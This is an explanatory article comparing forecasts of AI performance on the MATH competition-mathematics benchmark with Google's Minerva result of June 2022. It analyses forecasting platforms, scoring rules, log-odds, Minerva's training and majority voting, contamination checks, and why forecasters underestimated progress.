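# Forecasts of AI performance on the MATH benchmark and the Minerva result of June 2022

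## What was being forecast, and on which platforms?

In the late summer of 2021, the best AI score on MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, was 6.9%. Forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays cash prizes for accurate predictions, estimated that it would rise to 12.7% by 30 June 2022. On that day, Google announced Minerva, a language model for quantitative reasoning, which scored 50.3%.

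### The MATH dataset

MATH is a benchmark, a fixed set of test items that researchers use to compare AI systems. Eight researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, released it in March 2021, including Jacob Steinhardt, whose group later commissioned the Hypermind forecasts. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, wanted to test something that the language models of the day could not do. Those models could already carry out routine calculations, such as dividing large numbers or evaluating a function at a point, but a contest problem also requires the solver to recognize what kind of problem it is, choose among many possible tricks, and combine several steps without a mistake.

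The dataset contains 12,500 problems from American contests such as the AMC 10, the AMC 12 and the harder AIME, split into 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. They cover seven subjects: prealgebra, algebra, intermediate algebra, number theory, counting and probability, geometry, and precalculus. Each problem has a difficulty level from 1 to 5, relative to other problems in the same subject. The first few questions of the AMC 8, a contest for younger pupils, are often level 1, and AIME problems are level 5.

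In one problem, a boy has one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles, and the task is to count the different pairs he can choose. One pair is two yellows, and the other six each combine two of the four colours, so the answer is 7.

Every problem comes with a worked solution that ends in a boxed final answer, and only that answer is scored. A program compares the model's boxed answer with the correct one, ignoring harmless differences such as 0.5 instead of 1/2, a missing unit, or the order of a polynomial's factors. Grading therefore takes little effort and needs no human judgement, but a model can earn a point despite bad reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues print one attempt by GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, that reaches the correct minimum value of 8 through steps that make no sense.

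The MATH paper includes a rough comparison with people, in which six university students had one hour to solve 20 randomly drawn test problems, calculating by hand. A computer science PhD student who did not especially like mathematics got 8 right, or 40%. A student with no strong feelings about the subject got 13, and two who liked it got 14 and 15. A veteran of the US olympiad with a perfect AMC 10 score got 18. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad also got 18, losing two points to arithmetic slips. The gold medallist's score is the source of the 90% figure often used for expert performance on MATH. Six people and 20 problems are too few for precise estimates. By luck alone, a student whose true rate was 40% could easily score anything from 20% to 60%. Minerva's 50.3% would have placed it above the lowest-scoring student and below the other five.

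Language models in 2021 scored far below that. The best of them, the largest GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and scored 6.9% after extra training on a purpose-built collection of mathematics exercises. It solved around 15% of the easiest problems and 4% of the hardest. GPT-3, more than a hundred times larger, scored 5.2%, but it had no extra training and was given only eight sample questions and answers. When the researchers had GPT-2 write out its working before answering, its accuracy fell to 5.3%. They suspected that early mistakes led to further mistakes in the text that followed.

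Making GPT-2 fifteen times larger, from 0.1 billion to 1.5 billion parameters, raised its accuracy on MATH only from 5.4% to 6.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues extrapolated that a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40%. At 1.5 points per fifteenfold increase, gaining the remaining 33 points would take 22 more such increases. GPT-3 had only 1.75 × 10^11 parameters, so they called this route impractical and concluded that large gains would require new algorithms. A handful of small models is weak evidence for an extrapolation across 26 orders of magnitude, but forecasters had little else to go on in the summer of 2021.

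### How a question about the record works

The state of the art on a benchmark is the highest score reported for an eligible system by a given date. To turn this into a forecasting question, the question's author has to set the date, specify which systems are eligible and where a score must appear to count, and name someone to settle doubtful cases. The question's resolution is the ruling on the true answer.

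The MATH questions on Hypermind were set for 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. An eligible model could use "scratch space" to write out its working before it answered, and its makers could train it in any way that did not use the test problems. They did not have to release the model to the public, but they had to publish its score, either in a paper (on the preprint server arXiv or at a major machine-learning conference) or through an official channel of an industry laboratory, such as a company blog or a press release. Steinhardt decided ambiguous cases. The rules contained nothing about calculators or computer code, and people later argued over this gap.

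Minerva met these terms on the last possible day, 30 June 2022. If Google had published a day later, the score would have counted only towards the questions for 2023 and after.

Steinhardt had helped to build the dataset, his group had commissioned the questions, and he was the judge. From July 2022 he also published his own forecasts on the same benchmark. This overlap could have been awkward in a less clear-cut year, but he had very little to decide because the published score was 50.3%.

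Unlike an average, a record score cannot fall, so a forecaster in 2021 knew that the answer would be at least 6.9%. One team can raise the record with a single good result, however badly everyone else does. The forecaster has to predict the best of many attempts, some of them under way at companies that have announced nothing.

### Forecasts as probability distributions

Forecasters on Hypermind and Metaculus spread probability over the whole range of possible scores, and a headline figure such as 12.7% is only the centre of that distribution.

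A hypothetical forecaster might see a 5% chance of a score below 8%, a 50% chance of a score below 14%, and a 95% chance of a score below 30%. These three scores are the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the forecast. The 50th percentile, 14%, is the median, which the forecaster thinks the true score is equally likely to fall above or below. The range from 8% to 30% contains 90% of the probability and is called the 90% credible interval. If the score turns out to be 22%, the median was too low, but the score is still inside the interval. A score of 35% would be above the interval, where the forecaster placed only 5% of the probability.

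About one result in ten will fall outside a well-calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals, so a single miss proves little. The size of the miss matters more. This forecaster could reasonably dismiss a result of 32%, but not one of 80%.

A platform that pays people for forecasts of this kind needs a scoring rule, a formula that turns a distribution and a result into a score. Scoring rules aim to make forecasters enter their true probabilities (Sempere, 2023, *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*). A rule that succeeds is called proper, but some sensible-looking rules fail. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance and reports a probability q. Under a rule that pays q if the event happens and 1 − q if it does not, the expected payment is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.4q. This is largest when q is 1, so the forecaster earns most by pretending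 to be certain. A logarithmic rule instead gives a score of ln q if the event happens and ln(1 − q) if it does not. The expected score is then 0.7 ln q + 0.3 ln(1 − q), which is largest when q is 0.7, the forecaster's true belief.

For a quantity such as a benchmark score, the logarithmic scoring rule uses the probability density that the forecaster placed on the true value. Open Philanthropy (2023), a grant-making organisation, graded Metaculus forecasts with a version of this rule in which a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the whole range scores zero. On a range from 0 to 100, an even spread puts 1% of the probability on each point. A forecaster who put 4% on the point where the result fell would score ln 4, or about 1.4, while one who put 0.01% there would score about −4.6. Narrow forecasts therefore score well when they are right and very badly when they are wrong.

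Hypermind typically pays its forecasters under a proper scoring rule. Sempere points out that such rules often discourage people from sharing what they know. When competitors divide a fixed pot, a forecaster who explains a good argument in public gives up some of their winnings to the others.

### The questions on MATH

Steinhardt's group launched its contest on Hypermind in August 2021. It covered MATH, three other benchmarks and two questions about computing power. The other three benchmarks were a multiple-choice test of specialist knowledge, a video-recognition task and a test of how well image classifiers withstand deliberate tampering. Each topic had a $5,000 prize pool, which Hypermind was to pay out over the four years. About 60 to 70 people took part.

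Metaculus is a public platform that combines its users' forecasts into a community prediction, mostly without paying them. On 13 December 2021, half a year before Minerva, Barnett (2021) posted question 8840, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, which asked for the top score by the start of 2025. It did not ask for a forecast for June 2022, and it resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), question 11675, copied the Hypermind rules so that forecasters on the two sites would be predicting the same quantity. But it opened on 4 July 2022, four days after Google's announcement, and the first date it covered was June 2023. It closed on 29 June 2025 and was still unresolved that October.

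| Question set | Opened | What forecasters had to predict | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, for Steinhardt's group | August 2021, with the first forecasts in by September | Best score by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025 | 60 to 70 |
| Metaculus 8840, by Barnett | 13 December 2021 | Best score by the start of 2025 | 76 |
| Metaculus 11675 | 4 July 2022 | Best score by 30 June of 2023, 2024 and 2025 | 60 |

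Only the Hypermind set included June 2022, so the 12.7% forecast has no counterpart on Metaculus. MATH also came up in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 experts and superforecasters (generalists with strong measured track records) made predictions between June and October 2022. The MATH questions there covered 2024 and 2030.

### The Metaculus tournament of 2020

Steinhardt's contest is easily confused with *Forecasting AI Progress*, an earlier and larger Metaculus tournament with $50,000 in prizes. The tournament opened in December 2020, about three months before MATH existed. Open Philanthropy commissioned it, and Steinhardt has said that Open Philanthropy funded his questions too. Hypermind hosted both contests. Under a separate Open Philanthropy contract worth $121,124, it worked with Metaculus on the tournament and ran the same questions in parallel. Metaculus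 barred its entrants from also answering them on Hypermind. Phrases such as "the Hypermind AI forecasts" or "the Open Philanthropy forecasting questions" may therefore refer to either contest.

The tournament had 111 questions, on economic indicators, counts of research papers, computing hardware and benchmark scores. Open Philanthropy analysed the results and found that 69 questions had resolved unambiguously by June 2023, none of them about MATH. The benchmarks they covered include ImageNet and COCO, which test image recognition, SuperGLUE, which tests language understanding, and the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Open Philanthropy concluded that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks, but its evidence comes from tests like these.

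That leaves 42 questions, and given the dates, almost certainly none of them was about MATH. Metaculus planned to begin the first of three rounds in mid-December 2020 and the other two in mid-January 2021. Hendrycks and colleagues published MATH in March. The last round stayed open until mid-April, but entrants had to forecast every question in a round to qualify for a prize, which would have made late additions awkward. Each round also included questions that would resolve only after Metaculus had paid the prizes, usually more than two years out, which would explain why so many were outstanding in 2023. Sempere's examples include the number of papers on natural language processing up to January 2030, the share of US GDP from software and information services at the end of 2030, and the price-performance of graphics chips.

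## What did forecasters expect before Minerva, and how far off were they?

### The forecast for MATH

The median forecast on Hypermind was that AI would score 12.7% on MATH in June 2022, 21% in June 2023, 31% in June 2024 and 52% in June 2025. This was a bold forecast in 2021, when the best model failed more than nine problems in ten, and Steinhardt had expected lower scores.

Minerva's 50.3% on MATH was 1.7 points below the median forecast for 2025, but it came three years early. Two days after the announcement, Yuhuai Wu, one of the model's creators, wrote about the result in a chat forum for researchers who work on automated theorem proving. Wu listed the MATH score first among the model's achievements and added that forecasters had not expected it until 2025 (Wu, 2022, *Minerva*).

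The forecast for June 2022 was low and narrow. Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper wrote on their blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the Hypermind forecasters thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. That is 7.3 points above the median forecast of 12.7%, and Minerva scored 37.6 points above the median, about five times as far. Its score was therefore well outside the forecasters' 90% credible interval, and would still have been outside if their distribution had been twice as wide.

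The same forecasters gave AI about an even chance of passing 52% by 2025. They expected gradual gains over several years and saw almost no chance that the whole rise would come in one year.

### The size of the miss

In a workshop talk later that year, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, Steinhardt (2022) described progress on MATH as much faster than predicted. How much faster depends on the scale. Measured in percentage points, progress was about seven and a half times as fast, since the forecasters expected a rise of 5.8 points, from 6.9% to 12.7%, and the actual rise was 43.4 points.

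The alternative is to use log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. For a score p, that ratio is p/(1 − p). A model that scores 6.9% gets one problem right for every 13.5 it gets wrong, which gives log-odds of −2.60. At 12.7%, it gets one right for every 6.9 wrong, and the log-odds are −1.93. At 50.3%, right and wrong answers are almost equal in number, and the log-odds are 0.01. The forecasters therefore expected the log-odds to rise by 0.67, but they rose by 2.61, nearly four times as much. This means the forecasters expected the ratio of right to wrong answers to double, and it grew almost fourteenfold.

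The two measures give different results because a one-point gain raises the log-odds more near the bottom of the scale than in the middle. Going from 6.9% to 7.9% adds about 0.15 to the log-odds, while going from 49.3% to 50.3% adds only 0.04. All of the predicted rise was near the bottom, but much of the actual rise was further up.

For judging the pace of progress, log-odds are probably the fairer measure. A benchmark score cannot go below 0% or above 100%, and it often follows an S-shaped curve, with slow gains at the start, fast ones in the middle and slow ones again near the top. On a log-odds scale, the standard curve of this shape is a straight line. Hypermind's medians look quite different on the two scales:

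| Date | Median forecast | Rise in points | Log-odds | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 (actual record) | 6.9% | – | −2.60 | – |
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 5.8 | −1.93 | 0.67 |
| June 2023 | 21% | 8.3 | −1.32 | 0.60 |
| June 2024 | 31% | 10 | −0.80 | 0.52 |
| June 2025 | 52% | 21 | 0.08 | 0.88 |

In percentage points, the forecast rises faster each year, as Steinhardt noted when he first published the numbers. In log-odds, it rises almost steadily, by about two-thirds of a unit a year. The forecasters expected a total rise of 2.68 over four years, and Minerva's result was a rise of 2.61 in the first ten months. MATH scores may not follow an S-curve, but even on the log-odds scale, which is more favorable to the forecasters, they underestimated the speed of progress by a factor of almost four.

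### The other three benchmarks

Hypermind's forecasts were much closer for the other benchmarks in Steinhardt's contest: MMLU (a multiple-choice test), Something Something v2 (a video task) and adversarial CIFAR-10, which measures how often a classifier still recognizes small images after researchers alter them slightly to fool it.

| Benchmark | Median forecast for June 2022 | Result | Difference in points | Inside the 90% interval? |
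|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | No |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | Yes |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | Yes |

The forecasters' error on MMLU was less unusual than their error on MATH. Planned Obsolescence gives the 2021 starting score as 44%, so the forecasters expected a rise of about 13 points, and the actual rise was between 23 and 24. In log-odds, progress was a little under twice as fast as predicted. The result fell outside the forecast interval partly because the interval was narrow.

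If the forecasters had been well calibrated and the four results independent, two or more would have fallen outside the 90% intervals only about 5% of the time. But the results were not independent, because MATH and MMLU both test language models, and a good year for language models would raise both scores. Two misses out of four is therefore weaker evidence of overconfidence than it would be if the results were independent. Stronger evidence is how far the MATH result was from the forecast.

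Adversarial CIFAR-10 was the only benchmark on which progress fell short of the forecast, and also the only one that measured robustness. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because it suggested to him that machine learning capabilities were advancing quickly while safety properties were advancing slowly.

The results support the first half of that claim much better than the second. Half of all results should fall below a good forecaster's median, so a single result below it is unsurprising. This one was only 3.8 points below the median and inside the 90% interval. Also, if forecasters were too optimistic about robustness research, even a year of decent progress would fall short of their forecast.

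The robustness benchmark measures only how image classifiers cope with one kind of attack, so a language model could become safer or more dangerous without any change in that score. Steinhardt's inference would have been much stronger if results on several robustness tests had fallen short of forecasts while results on capability tests exceeded them. With only one robustness test, his worry is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak.

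### A result on the last possible day

If Google had published Minerva on 1 July, the question would have resolved at 6.9%, the previous record, which a fine-tuned GPT-2 had set more than a year earlier. Steinhardt heard that the timing of Google's announcement was a coincidence.

If the result had been 6.9%, the forecast of 12.7% would have been 5.8 points too high. That would have been the lowest possible result, at the bottom of the forecasters' distribution. Commentators might have concluded that the forecasters had been too optimistic about AI and mathematics.

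The median was wrong in either case, because no published score was near 12.7%. Forecasters had to guess both how large the next advance would be and when its developers would announce it. They could have split their probability between a score close to 6.9%, in case nobody published a serious attempt in time, and a much higher score, in case somebody did. A single peak around 12.7% suits a benchmark where frequent papers raise the record gradually, which was not the case for MATH.

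If Minerva had been released a day later, the forecast for June 2023 would have failed instead. Its 2021 median was 21%, and the answer would have been at least 50.3%. Forecasters had predicted that the log-odds would rise by 1.28 between 2021 and June 2023, so a rise of at least 2.61 would still have been about twice what they expected. Their forecast of 31% for 2024 was already too low. The release date made the error look about twice as large as it would have a year later.

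### The Metaculus tournament

Last-minute papers might also explain other forecasting failures. The 2020 Metaculus tournament helps test this because it had many more benchmark questions than Steinhardt's contest. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 resolved questions for Open Philanthropy and looked up the percentile of the forecast at which each true value fell. These percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100 if forecasters have no bias, and bunched towards the top if they underestimate progress.

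Taking all the questions together, Prieto found no significant departure from an even spread. But the forecasters erred in opposite directions on different kinds of questions. They underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. For example, they expected about 9,600 papers on natural language processing in the year to January 2022, and researchers posted about 8,100. They also overestimated the economic indicators, but by little enough that chance could explain it.

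Results were better than the forecast's 75th percentile on 15 of the 32 resolved benchmark questions, compared with the 8 an unbiased forecaster would expect. They were worse than the 25th percentile on 7, close to the expected 8. Many of the questions covered the same benchmark on different dates, so they provide less independent evidence than 32 unrelated questions would.

One of the 15 questions was what the best score would be on 14 January 2022 on COCO, a benchmark on which a program has to locate objects in photographs. Scores range from 0 to 100. Metaculus' median forecast was 58.9, with half of the probability between 57.6 and 62.1. The result was 63.3, at the 93rd percentile of the forecast. The median was clearly too low, but the result was inside the 90% interval, and the record had reached that level without a sudden leap.

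The forecast for the same benchmark in June 2021 was worse calibrated. The median was 57.4 and half of the probability lay between 57.3 and 57.6, so the forecasters expected almost no change in the four months between the question's close and its deadline. A paper published about a month after the close raised the record to 58.7, the 97th percentile of the forecast.

In percentile terms, no result in the tournament beat a benchmark forecast by more than this. The tournament therefore supports the view that forecasters in this period tended to underestimate benchmark performance, but none of its misses was close in size to the one on MATH. Prieto reviewed the tournament's largest misses and found no common cause. His impression was that none of them was caused by a paper published just before the deadline.

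The tournament's forecasters did not do well overall, despite the prize money. Their average logarithmic score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all resolved Metaculus questions of this type. Spreading probability evenly scores zero, and the forecasters did better than that on about 70% of the questions. The AI questions may have been harder than the rest, or the forecasters may have put in less effort.

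### Metaculus users and a bet on MATH

Barnett's Metaculus question about MATH (question 8840) had been open for six months when Google announced Minerva, so it could have provided an independent check on Hypermind's longer-range forecasts. But there appears to be no written record of the community's median from before 30 June 2022, and the final community estimate of 95% reflects three years of later news.

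Matthew Barnett's own views are better documented because he bet on them. In April 2022, a post on the forum LessWrong claimed there was more than a 30% chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous levels of capability within three to seven years. Barnett and a collaborator, Tamay Besiroglu, thought this was greatly overstated. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022), they offered to bet up to $1,000 against people who expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, to arrive soon.

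They listed seven milestones:

- more than 90% on MATH without a calculator
- more than 80% on every one of the subjects in MMLU
- more than 80% on the competition-level problems of APPS, a programming benchmark
- a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad
- a single training run that used more than 10^30 calculations, or hardware worth $1 billion at cloud-computing prices
- a robot that could reliably handle the dishes at close to human speed
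- Tesla cars that drove themselves with fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles

Barnett and Besiroglu would win if no more than one of these came true. They offered even odds for a deadline of 1 January 2026, or three-to-one odds in their favour for 1 January 2030. The ban on calculators followed the view of Dan Hendrycks, lead author of the MATH paper, that a solver that can run computer scripts rarely needs to be clever.

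Two people accepted. One, who posted as Tomás B., took the 2026 bet at $500 a side. Nathan Helm-Burger took the 2030 bet, risking $1,500 to win $500, which made sense only if he thought he had at least a 75% chance of winning. Barnett needed only a 25% chance to break even on average, and he said at the time that he would more likely than not lose the 2030 bet.

The bet gives no probability for MATH alone, because Barnett and Besiroglu would have lost if any two of the seven milestones were met. Some critics on the forum also pointed out that a person could believe the original 30% claim and still sensibly decline the bet. But the bet shows how hard MATH looked in the spring of 2022, since two people who followed AI closely listed a 90% score on it alongside an olympiad gold medal and a self-driving car.

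Minerva appeared less than three months later, and Barnett lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to about 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. He also downloaded the dataset and read through the problems, having previously relied on other people's written descriptions. Many were routine exercises in applying a formula. He noticed that nobody had fine-tuned a model larger than the GPT-2 that held the old record. He decided that MATH was easier than he had believed, and that Minerva was weaker evidence of language models' mathematical ability. One of his opponents in the bet replied that, if so, existing models had been more capable than their scores suggested, which was a reason to expect faster progress.

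Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, almost three years before the first deadline. He did not think he had strictly lost yet, but he was confident that he would. He thought that only the milestone about the dishes had been well judged, and he was surprised that so few people had taken the other side. He estimated that about 80% of MATH problems were routine, so a model needed only basic competence at the rest to reach 90%. Besiroglu conceded on 23 December 2023. By the start of 2025, a year before the first deadline, the best score on MATH was above 90%.

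## Why did the forecasts miss?

### How Minerva reached 50.3%

Minerva was built from PaLM, a general-purpose language model that Google announced in April 2022. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) took PaLM in three sizes, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, and trained each further on 38.5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of technical writing. The text came from 1.2 million arXiv papers and from web pages that contained mathematics. Programs that collect text from the web often remove formulas along with the formatting code, but the Minerva team's program kept them, so the training text included equations such as E = mc² in full.

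For each test problem, the team showed Minerva four other MATH problems with worked solutions, and it continued the pattern by writing its own steps and a final answer, a method called chain-of-thought prompting. The team did not train Minerva on the 7,500 MATH training problems. When they did try this with the smallest Minerva, its accuracy slipped from 14.1% to about 13%. The same training raised the smallest PaLM from 1.5% to 5.6%, so Minerva had probably already learned from the technical writing most of what it could have learned from the training problems.

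Finally, Minerva used majority voting. The largest model wrote 64 solutions to each problem, with some randomness in the wording and the steps, and submitted the most common final answer. This works because wrong attempts tend to produce many different answers, so the correct answer can be the most common even when most attempts are wrong. If a model reaches the correct answer in 30% of its attempts and any particular wrong answer in at most 10%, a vote over 64 attempts will almost always be right. Voting doesn't help when the model gives one wrong answer more often than the correct one.

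| Score on MATH | 62 billion parameters | 540 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM, one solution per problem | 4.4% | 8.8% |
| Minerva, one solution per problem | 27.6% | 33.6% |
| Minerva, majority voting | 43.4% | 50.3% |

For the largest model, the extra training added 24.8 points and voting added 16.7. Size mattered much less: with both the extra training and voting, the 540-billion-parameter model beat the 62-billion-parameter one by only 6.9 points. In log-odds, PaLM's 8.8% was 0.26 above the 2021 record, the extra training added 1.66, and voting added another 0.69. Hypermind's forecasters had expected a total rise of 0.67 over the whole period, about as much as voting alone added. Without voting, Minerva's 33.6% would still have beaten their median forecast for June 2024.

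These figures do not isolate the effect of every factor. PaLM's prompt contained the same four worked solutions, so the first row already includes their effect. The team did not report results for a version of Minerva trained on text without the formulas.

The largest PaLM had 360 times as many parameters as the GPT-2 model that held the old record, yet it scored only 1.9 points more. The comparison is rough, because GPT-2 had trained on mathematics exercises and PaLM had not. Still, Hendrycks and colleagues were about right that size alone would not be enough. Their pessimistic extrapolation implies a score of about 10% for a model as large as PaLM.

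### Checks for memorized problems

Some MATH problems are on the web, so a model trained on web pages could have been trained on some of the test problems. If that happened, the forecasters may have been right about AI's mathematical ability and failed only to predict the leak. Lewkowycz and colleagues checked for this in three ways, each using the 62-billion-parameter model.

The researchers began with the 100 problems that the model answered correctly by the largest majorities, because it was most likely to have memorized these. They used a program to compare the problems with the web pages in the training data, then read the 250 closest matches. Many came from homework-help sites, but none contained any of the 100 problems. The search covered fewer than one in twenty of the about 2,170 test problems the model had solved.

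Next they rewrote 20 problems that the model had solved, changing either the wording or the numbers. A model that had memorized the originals should do worse on the altered versions, but this one did not do clearly worse. Finally, they compared the model's solutions with the official ones. For 160 of the 5,000 test problems, at least one of its 256 attempts closely resembled the official solution, usually because the solution was short. Even if the model had copied all 160, removing them would lower its score by only about three points.

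The 540-billion-parameter model could have memorized more than the 62-billion-parameter one, and these checks would miss some forms of memorization, such as a partly memorized solution from a different source. But memorization would have to account for most of the score to explain the gap between it and the forecast of 12.7%, and the team found no evidence that it did.

Minerva also reached some right answers through bad reasoning. The researchers read the 62-billion-parameter model's solutions to 100 random problems and estimated that 8% of its correct answers rested on faulty or incomplete reasoning, rising to 30% at the hardest level. If the same overall rate applied to the model that scored 50.3%, that model would have solved about 46% of the problems with sound reasoning, which is still more than three times the forecast.

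### What forecasters could have known

The Hypermind contest accepted forecasts until the end of September 2021, according to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022). Most of the work behind Minerva came out later, as the dates in Lewkowycz and colleagues' reference list show.

| Ingredient or forerunner | First published | Public when the contest closed? |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training on mathematics exercises, in the MATH paper | March 2021 | Yes |
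| Sampling many solutions and selecting among them, for computer code | July 2021 | Yes |
| A trained "verifier" that picks the best of many solutions to school word problems | October 2021 | No |
| "Scratchpads", on which a model writes intermediate steps | November 2021 | No |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | January 2022 | No |
| Majority voting over chains of thought | March 2022 | No |
| PaLM | April 2022 | No |

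In September 2021, the evidence from MATH itself indicated that models were less accurate when they wrote out their working. Even people inside Google could not have known how well Minerva would perform. Its training data included web pages captured in January 2022, so the team could not have finished the dataset until after the contest had closed.

The value of mathematical text was easier to see. Hendrycks and colleagues had given GPT-2 extra training on 23 gigabytes of exercises, and their smallest version, with 0.1 billion parameters, scored 5.4%. A version of GPT-3 130 times larger, trained on MATH problems but not on the exercises, scored 5.6%. Barnett's observation that nobody had fine-tuned a model larger than GPT-2 is therefore true only of training that included the exercises. The obvious next experiment was to train a large model on a large amount of mathematics. Minerva's technical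 dataset was 118 gigabytes, five times the size of the exercises. A careful reader of the MATH paper could have guessed that somebody would try this, but not when or how well it would work.

By the spring of 2022, forecasters had much more evidence available. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei et al., 2022) showed that voting, which means sampling many solutions and choosing the most common final answer, improved all four of the language models tested, on every task. Voting needed no extra training, so anyone with access to a model could use it. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, voting over 40 solutions raised PaLM's score from 56.5% to 74.4%. A forecaster who saw this could reasonably have expected a large gain on MATH too.

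A forecaster could also have tested a public model on MATH. Lewkowycz and colleagues gave davinci-002, then OpenAI's latest public model, the same four-example prompt as Minerva. It scored 19.1% without voting or any special training in mathematics, nearly three times the published record and well above the Hypermind median of 12.7% for June. Such a score would not have counted until someone published it, but it would have shown that a public model could already beat the median forecast.

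The forecasters could not have used any of this, because their contest had closed months earlier. They deserve some blame for assigning so little probability to an unforeseen advance, but not for failing to predict majority voting.

### Prizes, software and skill

Poor incentives may help explain why the forecasts missed. Each benchmark's prize pool averaged about $20 per entrant for each of the four yearly questions. The June 2022 question was probably worth less, since Steinhardt notes that later years paid more. Only $3,000 of the contest's $30,000 was for 2022. If Hypermind split that evenly among the six topics, the MATH question paid about $8 per entrant. That gave forecasters little reason to do much research, although the best could expect to earn more than the average.

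Hypermind's software also handicapped the forecasters. On some questions, it limited a forecast's standard deviation (how widely its probability is spread), so forecasters who were very unsure had to enter a distribution that overstated their confidence. Steinhardt also considered whether the forecasters lacked the right skills, since most forecasting contests concern geopolitics.

A forecast by Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong track record and a particular interest in AI, helps to test these explanations. Steinhardt paid the group about $2,500 to predict the best MATH score in 2026, using software that let them draw any distribution they liked. Minerva's 50.3% fell at around the 75th percentile of their forecast, meaning they saw about a one-in-four chance that AI would do better than that by 2026. The Hypermind crowd, who were paid a few dollars each, had given roughly even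 odds of reaching 52% by June 2025. Samotsvety were more pessimistic than the crowd despite having better pay, a free choice of distribution and more knowledge of AI.

The other forecast came from Eli Lifland, who entered the Hypermind contest. In his *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020-2022* (2022), he reports ranking first on the forecasting site INFER and ninth on Metaculus. Minerva's score was even further outside his published Hypermind distribution for MATH than outside the crowd's.

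Lifland had complained about Hypermind's limits on the width of forecasts, but he said in a reply to Steinhardt that he had not reached the limit on the MATH question. He had wanted to combine several distributions, as Metaculus allows, so that he could put a narrow peak on top of a long tail. With that option he would probably have put more weight on high scores, but he was 90% sure that 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile. For MMLU, he thought there was a 40% chance that wider limits would have brought the result inside his 90% interval. The software may therefore explain some of the smaller miss on MMLU, but it explains little of the miss on MATH.

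These are only two forecasts, and they may not be independent, because Lifland was a member of Samotsvety. They can't rule out that prize money and software make a difference, but they make it hard to believe that a better-run contest would have come near 50.3%. Lifland missed badly on MATH and MMLU but still came 70th out of 146, slightly above the middle, in the contest's 2022 ranking across all questions. This suggests that many other entrants also made large errors.

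### Would AI researchers have done better?

When Steinhardt saw the Hypermind forecasts in August 2021, he was surprised by how optimistic they were. He had expected MATH to stay hard for some time, and he doubted that even the top of his own range for 2025 would have included 50%. The crowd's trend seemed to imply a score of 80% by 2028, which struck him as wild. He assumed that the forecasters were right and he was wrong, and wanted to know how they had reached their figures.

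After Minerva, Steinhardt argued that the median machine-learning researcher would have done worse than the forecasters. He thought he expected somewhat faster progress than most of his colleagues, and some of his students thought the gap was larger. If he was too pessimistic, the typical researcher was presumably more so. He also recalled that when his group released MATH, at least one person called it pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

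This is plausible, but Steinhardt acknowledged that no researchers had registered forecasts in advance. He had recorded his surprise at other people's numbers, but no precise number of his own. The argument depends on his impression of what his colleagues believed, and people easily remember the one critic who turned out to be wrong. A year later, in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he still described the evidence that experts had underestimated progress as anecdotal.

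The median researcher may also be the wrong comparison. By the spring of 2022, the few people at Google who were training Minerva were best placed to predict the score. Their forecasts would have barely changed the median in a survey of the whole field, and they had strong reasons not to share what they knew before the announcement.

### The case for a wider forecast

Lifland later concluded that he had underestimated how many easy improvements researchers would find once GPT-3 had drawn attention to language models, and that he had paid too little attention to how quickly scores usually rise on new language benchmarks. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, models overtook humans in about a year and a half.

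Owain Evans, an AI researcher, argued in a comment on Steinhardt's post that forecasters had few results to go on. In 2021, the only results on MATH came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, and neither had used chain-of-thought prompting or voting. A low record after so few attempts is weak evidence of how hard a benchmark is. Evans thought forecasters should have spread their probability widely and given more than a 5% chance to a score as high as 80%.

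A simple model shows why the number of previous attempts matters. If every attempt on a benchmark is equally likely to be the best, the chance that at least one of the next four will set a record is 4/6, or 67%, after two attempts and 4/54, or about 7%, after 50. Real attempts improve over time, so both figures are probably too low, but a new record is still more likely on a benchmark with few attempts. The model doesn't predict how large a new record will be, which is a reason to widen the forecast as well as raise it.

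Evans also suggested that scores in mathematics might rise in jumps, because a model that learns to do arithmetic or basic algebra reliably can suddenly solve many different problems. Minerva's errors fit this idea. Lewkowycz and colleagues examined 201 problems that the 62-billion-parameter model solved and the 8-billion-parameter model got wrong. In 70 of them, the smaller model's main mistake was in calculation.

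Evans's example of a sudden rise was LAMBADA, a test in which a model guesses the last word of a passage. The best score went from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the paper that introduced the test. That is a rise of 2.50 in log-odds, almost the same as the 2.61 on MATH. A forecaster who had looked up LAMBADA in 2021 would have found a close precedent for Minerva.

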